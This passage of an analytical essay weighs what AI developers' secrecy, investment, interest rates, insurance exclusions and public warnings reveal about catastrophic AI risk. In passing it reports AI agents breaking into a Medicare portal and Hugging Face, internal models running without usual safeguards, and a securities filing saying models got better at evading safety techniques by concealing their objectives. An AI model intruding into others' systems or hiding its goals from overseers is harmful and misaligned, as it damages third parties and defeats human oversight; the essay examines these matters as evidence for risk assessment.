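The difference is small, but the public version was more reassuring. METR, which had seen the private report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed so far.

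METR had been more critical of the previous edition of the risk report, published in February. That edition relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the survey had a small sample and its questions lacked detail. Secrecy made the report's weak argument for low risk harder to check, but the weakness of the argument doesn't prove that the risk was high.

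Outsiders know about these problems because Anthropic gave METR access. Another developer's research might be speeding up just as much, but if that developer gave evaluators no access, there would be no redactions to find. Counting known examples of hidden evidence could therefore make the more open companies look more secretive.

### Models that only their developers use

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Outsiders who look only at public models can misjudge how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz points out that someone judging by Anthropic's public models alone could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, but otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR included internal models.

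A developer can have ordinary reasons for keeping a model in-house. The model may be unfinished or too expensive to offer to millions of customers, or it may have failed a safety test, in which case holding it back is the responsible choice. Unreleased models are therefore little evidence that a developer is hiding something terrible.

But the risk can increase when outsiders don't know about these models, whatever the developer's reason for keeping them in-house. Governments and security teams can't prepare for abilities they don't know about, and faster progress makes the problem worse. At 1.9 times the old pace, keeping a model in-house for six months can put its developer as far ahead of the public as more than 11 months would have before.

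Internal models can also harm people outside the company. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was one of OpenAI's internal models. Satellite photographs can show how large a developer's data centres are, but not whether the computers inside are running a public chatbot or thousands of agents without the usual safeguards.

Outside testing often comes too late to help with this. Of the nine developers in the safety index, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests relate to internal use, and it indicated that the testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. If the model had been prone to sabotage or breaking into other systems, it could have done either before the testing ended.

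### Secrecy as a symptom and as a cause

Secrecy may be a symptom of danger, if developers keep quiet because they have found something dangerous, or a cause of it, if keeping quiet makes an accident or misuse more likely. People who argue about AI companies often confuse the two, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose that every developer in an industry keeps its safety tests secret, and that 20% of the developers have overlooked a serious flaw in their models. Secrecy doesn't help outsiders identify those developers, because the others are secretive too, so its likelihood ratio is 1. But secrecy still makes the industry more dangerous if outside researchers would find half of the flaws by seeing the tests, and the developers would then fix them. Publishing the tests would cut the share of developers with a flawed model from 20% to 10%.

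Secrecy can also be a sign of danger and still reduce that danger, as American physicists hoped when they stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Similarly, when an AI developer refuses to publish a model's instructions for making a virus, the refusal suggests that the model can produce dangerous information, but publishing the instructions would be more dangerous than withholding them.

The strongest argument that secrecy causes danger is that it hinders shared safety standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the industry needs such technical standards to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody can write them without knowing what each company does and how well it works. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for companies to exchange this information privately, so their researchers learn about rivals' safety methods mainly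 from published papers and reports, which rarely contain enough detail for another company to repeat the work.

Publication would also let scientists who don't work for an AI company take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster development than company employees do, so Cotra expects them to favour a different balance between safety and speed. They could also judge the evaluators' work. If METR published only its conclusions, readers would have trouble telling a thorough investigation from a lenient one. Cotra works for METR, so she has an interest in how people view evaluators, but the publication she argues for would expose her employer to more criticism.

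Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR did not share the prompts it used in its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The objection to publishing is most serious for evidence about AI research, because a detailed account of how Anthropic's models speed up its work could help other developers do the same. If rapid progress is the main danger, publishing that account might increase the danger.

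Anthropic's redactions could therefore reduce the danger by slowing its rivals, or increase it by preventing other scientists from noticing a mistake. Judging which effect is larger requires seeing the redacted material. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report and subpoena Anthropic to get it. If Congress kept the report confidential, its members and their advisers could examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, but other scientists still could not check it.

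## Does heavy investment in AI show that it is safe, or that it is dangerous?

Although AI developers can redact their reports, the companies that pay for AI can't hide hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. People who can't see the companies' evidence therefore try to infer what the companies believe from what they spend, as the LessWrong posters did with Google's purchases in 2014.

One argument is that the spending shows that AI is safe. The companies know more about the technology than anyone else, and their owners and staff would die along with everyone else in a global catastrophe. They would not pay for their own destruction, so they must have good reason to think it won't happen.

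Others find the same spending alarming. They argue that nobody spends this much on an ordinary product, so the companies must expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful, and anything that powerful could do extraordinary harm. A sceptic can reply to both sides that the companies would invest whether AI was safe or dangerous, provided they expected to profit. The sceptic has the best case, although the spending is still weak evidence.

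### How much the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the data centres and chips used for AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the five companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers).

| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billions) | Compared with US GDP |
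|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The percentages are rough because the totals include warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI, and because the companies spend some of the money outside the United States. For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

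Wachter and Wachter also use the spending to estimate what the companies expect. If the companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, as the paper assumes, the planned spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. Their model includes sudden jumps in productivity but no accidents or misuse, so it can be used to estimate how useful the companies expect AI to be, but not how dangerous.

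The companies could also be wrong about how useful AI will be. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that temporary optimism can raise share prices enough to start an investment boom that realistic valuations would not have supported.

### Would a company fund its own destruction?

Suppose an AI project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it goes well, the company gains $100 billion and society as a whole gains $1,000 billion. In a catastrophe, society loses $10,000 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, because that is all it has.

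| | Gain if the project goes well (billions) | Loss in a catastrophe (billions) | Expected result (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $100 | $500 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = +$40 |
| Society | $1,000 | $10,000 | 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −$100 |

A well-informed company that cares only about money will go ahead, even though society would be better off if it didn't. It will go ahead at any risk below one in six, while society loses on average once the risk is above one in 11. An outsider who sees the company investing can conclude that it puts the risk below one in six, which is not very reassuring when the possible loss is $10,000 billion.

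The company and society reach different answers because most of the loss falls on people outside the company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes this argument about AI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he compares AI developers with fossil fuel companies and with the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. In his view, those companies took risks because they could profit while other people suffered the harm.

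Lawsuits are meant to reduce this problem by making companies pay for the harm they do, but a court can't collect more than a company has, and limited liability generally protects its shareholders' other property. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care or buy insurance. In the example, victims could sue for $10,000 billion but collect only $500 billion. A start-up with the same project but only $50 billion to lose would go ahead at any risk below two in three, so outsiders could learn even less from its decision to invest.

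Forcing the company to pay for the whole loss would create the opposite problem. The company would refuse any project with a risk above about 1%, including many that would benefit society, because it would bear all the losses but receive only a tenth of the gains. Its refusal to invest under such a law would therefore not show that the project was too dangerous.

People risk their own lives as well as their money, and some accept more risk than others. This weakens the argument that a company's managers and shareholders would not fund their own destruction, though that argument is most persuasive for extinction, which would kill them too. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would take the offer as proof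 that the jump was safe, even though the driver would also die if it failed.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might help humanity survive other threats. Someone who agreed with him could build AI while believing it had a 2% chance of killing everyone. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

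Häggström also describes the first nuclear test, in July 1945, which physicists carried out despite some doubt about its safety. They had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The atmosphere did not ignite, so anyone reassured by the decision to go ahead would have been right. But the United States was at war, and the physicists had reasons to go ahead unrelated to safety.

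Experts can also misjudge a danger to themselves, despite a strong interest in staying alive. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives several examples. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. These stories are memorable because most inventors survive their inventions, so they don't show how often experts make such mistakes.

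### Why a worried company might keep going

A company may believe that AI is dangerous and still invest, because stopping would remove little of the danger. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%. If one stops, it gives up all its profits from AI, but the risk falls only to about 7.8%. The risk falls by even less if the others hire its researchers and take over its customers. Managers who think their own company is the most careful may even believe that stopping would make a catastrophe more likely.

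*Making Sense of the Death Race* applies similar reasoning to individual researchers, who may expect AI to be built with or without them and decide they might as well take the salary. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for joining the race. But the paper gives more weight to over-optimism and to a culture in which people have grown used to extreme risks than to such calculations.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding more teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. The danger also grows when the teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skip precautions. Openness about progress can therefore make a race more dangerous, although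 openness about safety methods might not.

If companies are racing, their spending is weak evidence that they think AI is safe. Each may be investing mainly because the others are.

### One optimist is enough

The companies that invest are also not a fair sample of those that could have. Suppose that ten developers consider a project that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

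1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and the group acts too often even if every member is careful and means well. The philosophers suggest that each member should also give weight to the others' judgement.

The curse also affects what outsiders can learn from seeing a developer go ahead. Suppose each developer would recognise a safe project as safe nine times out of ten. At least one would then almost certainly go ahead with a safe project, compared with a 65% chance for a dangerous one. Seeing somebody go ahead is therefore only slightly reassuring. It has a likelihood ratio for danger of about 0.65, which would lower a 10% estimated probability of danger to just under 7%.

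Outsiders would learn far more from the number of developers that went ahead. If seven out of ten went ahead, and each had judged independently, the project would almost certainly be safe. But AI companies don't judge independently, because they read the same research, hire from one another, and watch what their rivals spend. If one company's mistake spreads to the rest, ten investments may be only slightly stronger evidence of safety than one.

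Spending figures also leave out people who thought AI too dangerous to build and so never started a company. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, some people already worried in 2015 that controlling a superintelligent AI might be as hard as launching a rocket, and none of them founded OpenAI.

### Does the spending show that AI is dangerous?

Companies invest where they expect to make a profit, and profitable technologies range from harmless to deadly. Telecommunications companies spent heavily on cables in the 1990s, and the main harm was that investors lost money. Cigarette makers earned large profits for decades from a product that killed many of its customers. A technology that attracts little investment, such as an engineered virus, can also be very dangerous.

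Still, the alarming argument is partly right, because heavy spending is evidence that AI will be powerful, and a powerful technology can do more harm. Suppose that an outsider thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance if AI becomes very powerful and a 1% chance if it doesn't. At first the outsider gives very powerful AI a 20% chance, so the overall risk of catastrophe is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

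After seeing how much the companies are spending, the outsider raises the chance of very powerful AI to 60%. The risk of catastrophe rises to

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%.

The spending has more than doubled the outsider's estimate, but only because it makes powerful AI seem more likely. It gives no reason to change the 10% figure, which is what people who agree that AI will be powerful usually argue about. Someone who has seen what today's models can do will also learn less from the spending than someone who has never used one.

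Spending can also make AI more dangerous if it speeds up development before researchers have found reliable ways to control the technology. That would be a reason to worry about the investment even if it were no evidence of what the companies believe.

### What interest rates suggest

Economists have also looked at interest rates for signs of what investors who don't build AI expect from it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected AI either to transform the economy or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, and when they save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

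A simplified version of the standard formula is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of extinction + growth ÷ *σ*

Here "impatience" is how much people prefer to spend now rather than later, and *σ* measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. If *σ* is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. Adding a 5% annual risk of extinction raises it to 8%. But 7% growth with no extinction risk would also give 8%.

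So an outsider could not tell from a high rate whether investors expected a boom or a disaster. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model, in which "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices. Share prices are even harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could raise profits but also the interest rate that investors use to discount them.

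Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using forecasts for 89 countries. On average, real rates were about half a percentage point higher for each extra point of expected growth, although growth explained only a small part of the differences in rates. Evidence on how the fear of death affects saving is more limited. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy, and a comparison of 19 countries in the 1980s suggested that people saved less where more of them feared nuclear war.

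When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He said this was still within historical norms and far below what he would expect if investors were confident that AI would soon make the economy grow by 30% a year.

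Bond investors therefore don't seem to expect a high risk of extinction either. This is mild evidence that the risk isn't high, but they may know less about AI than its developers do. Someone who fears extinction may also keep saving, because savings only matter if people survive. A smaller risk would be almost impossible to detect in interest rates. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year would amount to almost 3% over 30 years, but it would raise interest rates by only 0.1 percentage points, less than many ordinary economic events do.

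### How bond markets react to new models

Economists have tried to isolate AI's effect on interest rates by looking at how rates move when developers release new models. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, revised in July 2026, examines 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns investors get on government bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

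In the simplest model, this would mean that good news about AI progress made investors expect slower growth, or made extinction and extreme abundance seem less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if beliefs about these extreme outcomes explained the whole effect, each release would have lowered their annual probability by about 0.1 percentage points, and all 30 releases together by nearly three points. They acknowledge that this seems surprisingly large, and consider other explanations.

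One explanation is that AI may make wealthy people richer, and they save much of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down. Another is that AI may make government debt safer, so investors accept lower yields. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig and his coauthors, Kung and Paron, point out that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default around the releases, which counts against this second explanation.

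Yields also seem to depend on the type of model released. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell when developers released closed models but rose when they released models with open weights. The rise may be because investors expect open models to spread the benefits of AI more widely, or because they think open models are more dangerous.

Economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca argued in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) that people might compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which would raise rates. A year later he published a model in which AI could lower them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected to the original argument, saying that growth "is not really one thing". For example, people who expect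 to be much richer may keep saving if they can spend their future wealth on kinds of goods that don't exist yet.

The recent rise in interest rates isn't good evidence that investors fear AI. Estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in these estimates in the three days around each major AI release and found a total fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. AI news therefore doesn't seem to explain the rise.

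### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a danger, so their decisions might seem a better guide. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. According to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), by November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to other people's property, and through policies that cover professional mistakes.

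The insurance market is far from united on AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available.

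An insurer can have good reasons to exclude a risk that is not especially likely. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. But if all the customers use the same AI model, one fault could affect them all at once. The insurer would then have a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected payout is the same, but paying $1 billion could bankrupt the insurer.

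Insurers also avoid risks they can't yet price. They have decades of records on house fires and very few on AI agents. American home insurance policies usually exclude nuclear accidents, even though these are rare. So an AI exclusion is better evidence that insurers are uncertain, or fear many claims at once, than that they expect AI to do great harm.

Also, most of these policies cover businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. Their insurers worry about risks such as a chatbot giving bad advice or software unlawfully rejecting job applicants. They have little financial reason to consider human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

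### Which spending would be more informative?

A company would build data centres whether or not it had found a danger in its AI, so outsiders can learn little from that spending about whether the AI is safe. They can learn more from spending that a company would be much more likely to choose in one case than in the other.

Spending on safety seems a more promising measure, but a small safety budget is poor evidence that there is little to fear. Suppose that, in the earlier example, safety research could cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. That would be worth $550 billion to society but only $30 billion to the company, because the company would bear so little of the loss. If the research cost $40 billion, the company would refuse to pay for it, even if it fully understood the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society is investing far too little in AI safety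 even under fairly conservative assumptions, although its results depend heavily on how much people dislike risk.

A large safety budget could mean that a company has found something alarming, that it is unusually careful, or that its customers want a safer product. To judge which, outsiders would need to know what the money pays for. A company has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, but less of one to study whether its models might sabotage its own research. If it suddenly tripled its spending on that study, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it had seen something worrying.

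A delay can also be informative, because a company loses revenue while it holds back a finished model. Suppose that 60% of developers with an alarming test result delay the release, compared with 10% of the rest, who may be fixing ordinary faults or waiting for more computing power. A delay would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the probability of an alarming result from, say, 10% to 40%. Delaying would also be responsible, so outsiders who punished every company that delayed would give the others a reason to release on time.

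Insurance for AI developers could provide an estimate of risk. If an insurer charged $10 billion a year to cover a developer for a $500 billion accident, it would probably think the annual chance of such an accident was below 2%, since the premium also has to cover its costs and profit. The estimate would be most informative if the insurer had studied the developer's unpublished test results. A developer that bought this insurance voluntarily would also be paying for something that, as Shavell showed, companies with limited assets have little reason to buy.

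This would work only for accidents that an insurer could afford. In the earlier example, a fair premium for the full $10,000 billion loss would be $1,000 billion, ten times what the company hoped to gain, and no insurer could pay the claim. An insurer's refusal to cover a smaller accident could also be informative. If a developer let several insurers inspect its models and none would cover a $1 billion accident at any price, that would be much more worrying than an AI exclusion in a shopkeeper's policy.

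## Do the companies' own warnings count as evidence?

The leaders of AI companies also tell the public what they believe, often in frightening terms. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Few manufacturers have talked about their own product this way, and critics suspect that the companies benefit from it.

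### The case that the warnings are marketing

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about a future catastrophe so that politicians pay less attention to harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril argues that this is new among dangerous industries. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and nuclear power companies always played down the risk or scale of a reactor accident.

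Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. But in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of an open letter from AI executives and praised the industry's voluntary rules. Some months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

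The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) notes that Amodei published an essay about five kinds of existential risk from AI in January 2026, and that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days later. The article calls the essay "a pitch deck too", because investors like to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history and that the company building it is the responsible one. It also finds Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, too mild for someone who really expects AI to threaten civilisation within a year or two. It argues that everyone in the race understands the danger but competition keeps them from stopping, and it doesn't accuse Amodei of lying.

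The timing proves little. Investors seldom agree to invest $30 billion in 17 days, so negotiations had probably begun before the essay came out. Anthropic also issues so many warnings that almost any funding round will follow one. Funding has followed a cheerful essay too. Amodei published one in October 2024, and Amazon announced another $4 billion investment in Anthropic the next month.

If the companies talked about catastrophe to escape regulation, the plan partly backfired. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, which followed, both deal with catastrophic risk and place their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

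The comparison with tobacco can also support the opposite conclusion. If denial usually benefits companies in a dangerous industry, a company that admits to danger is giving up that benefit, which is a reason to believe it. Kayser-Bril's best answer is that technology companies still deny the harm their current products do. He points out that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a recent addiction trial that the evidence against those products was too weak. A warning that some future model might kill everyone doesn't give today's customers grounds to sue.

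### What the companies' defenders reply

People worried about AI long before the companies had anything to sell. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, another part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that the two men warned Musk and Sam Altman against starting OpenAI. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the concerns go back decades, according to openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thought most of them were scared of what they were a few years from building.

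Another reply is that if fear helped sell AI, more technology companies would encourage it. The Obsolete Newsletter collected executives' statements in late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Musk was the only current head of a large technology company who said outright that AI might end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called such fears "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called them "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which had gained more than almost any other company from the AI boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

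That survey is now two years old, and the leaders of several AI companies have since called for slower development. The survey is also consistent with a narrower version of the marketing theory. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so warnings could help its business even if they would do nothing for Nvidia, which sells chips to careful and careless developers alike.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the hardest case to interpret. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. The Obsolete Newsletter attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that his views may really have changed. A reader replied that Altman had behaved like someone who used fear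 to win support and dropped it when safety began to cost money. In response, the newsletter largely accepted that some people had exploited fear of AI, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

Neither side's account of the executives' motives can show whether AI is dangerous. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* points out that whether a danger is real doesn't depend on whether talking about it is profitable.

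### What would a false warning cost?

A statement is better evidence when an insincere speaker would lose more than they gained by making it. Suppose that pausing training to repair a model would lose a company $300 million in sales, and that looking careful is worth $100 million to any company. One company believes the repair would remove a 5% chance of a $10 billion accident, while another thinks there is nothing to repair.

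| | Fears an accident ($ millions) | Doesn't fear one ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking careful | +100 | +100 |
| Expected loss avoided | +500 | 0 |
| Lost sales | −300 | −300 |
| Result | +300 | −200 |

Only the frightened company pauses, so outsiders who see a pause can infer that the company is frightened. If the pause cost just $50 million, both companies would pause for the publicity. If it cost more than $600 million, neither would, so outsiders could not take the lack of a pause as a sign of confidence.

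A company's belief is still only indirect evidence of danger, because the company may be wrong. Suppose that companies believe in a danger 80% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. A warning known to be sincere would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, raising the estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 18%. If half of the companies that didn't believe in the danger also issued warnings, a warning would raise the estimate only to 12.5%. If all of them did, it would stay at 10%. So proof that the warnings are pure marketing would remove a reason to worry about AI without giving a reason to think it safe.

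### Essays and interviews

Companies give up the least when they issue warnings in interviews and essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also worried him. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

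Amodei gave dates, so he will lose some credibility if nothing of the kind looks possible by September 2027. But he wrote about what could happen, and forecasters can usually defend such a claim even if the event never happens. The most useful evidence in the essay is the Hugging Face attack. METR investigated it separately, so readers don't have to trust Amodei to conclude that AI agents can break into other people's systems.

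Amodei's proposals are more revealing. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies then coordinate to limit the pace of AI development, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so a leading company could propose one without expecting to lose its position. Admitting evaluators was riskier because they could publish criticism of Anthropic, as METR soon did.

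In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without humans. Asking for a law is riskier for Anthropic than praising restraint, because a law would bind the company even if it later changed its mind, though it would bind its rivals too. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. That claim is as easy to make as any other, so it is weak evidence until somebody checks what the company gave up.

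### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California, partly over Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

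The plaintiffs object to rivals making a private agreement, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked in his essay for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Before that, in June, Felstead (2026) had pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid a coordinated pause. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work.

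The lawsuit is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are insincere. If the companies never meant to slow down, their subscribers have lost nothing. The plaintiffs need a court to find that the leaders' words amounted to an agreement, but four people publicly supporting the same idea on the same day is weak evidence of one.

The case may also change how outsiders should read later statements. An executive who publicly supports a joint slowdown now knows that a plaintiff may quote them in court, so speaking up takes more conviction than it did in early September. If an executive stops talking about slowing down, they may just be following a lawyer's advice.

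Warning about AI also brought the companies political opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. They may want it because they believe their own warnings.

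### What a securities filing adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, describing the risks to investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well they were aligned.

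Journalists emphasized the length of these warnings, but length mostly reflects how cautious a company's lawyers are. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. The second-longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and hardly anyone thinks quantum computers will cause human extinction.

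Legal liability makes a filing less likely than an essay to omit an important risk, but it does little to discourage unnecessary warnings. Investors who lose money can sue if a company made a false statement about something important or left out a risk it should have disclosed. They would struggle to claim damages because a disaster the company had warned about never happened.

Anthropic would have found this warning especially hard to omit. Before the filing, one of its researchers had resigned, saying that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* The State of AI said that if the company underplayed the danger, a senior member of its own safety staff would be on record contradicting it. The risk factor shows that people at Anthropic take extinction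 seriously, but outsiders had already heard this from those people.

An exaggerated warning could still have cost Anthropic money by frightening buyers. The company planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising between $56 billion and $63 billion, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026), dated 17 November. If the warning lowered the price by 1%, Anthropic would raise about $600 million less. Most investors had already heard the warning, though, so the real effect was probably much smaller.

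Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, the filing is evidence against the idea that Anthropic warns of catastrophe to attract investors, because the company was more restrained in a document written for investors than its chief executive had been in public.

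A specific statement in the amendments is better evidence than the general warnings. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, then told them on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Investors could sue over a false claim of this kind, since faster progress might persuade them to pay more for the shares. They could also compare the statement with METR's partly redacted assessment, published five days earlier.

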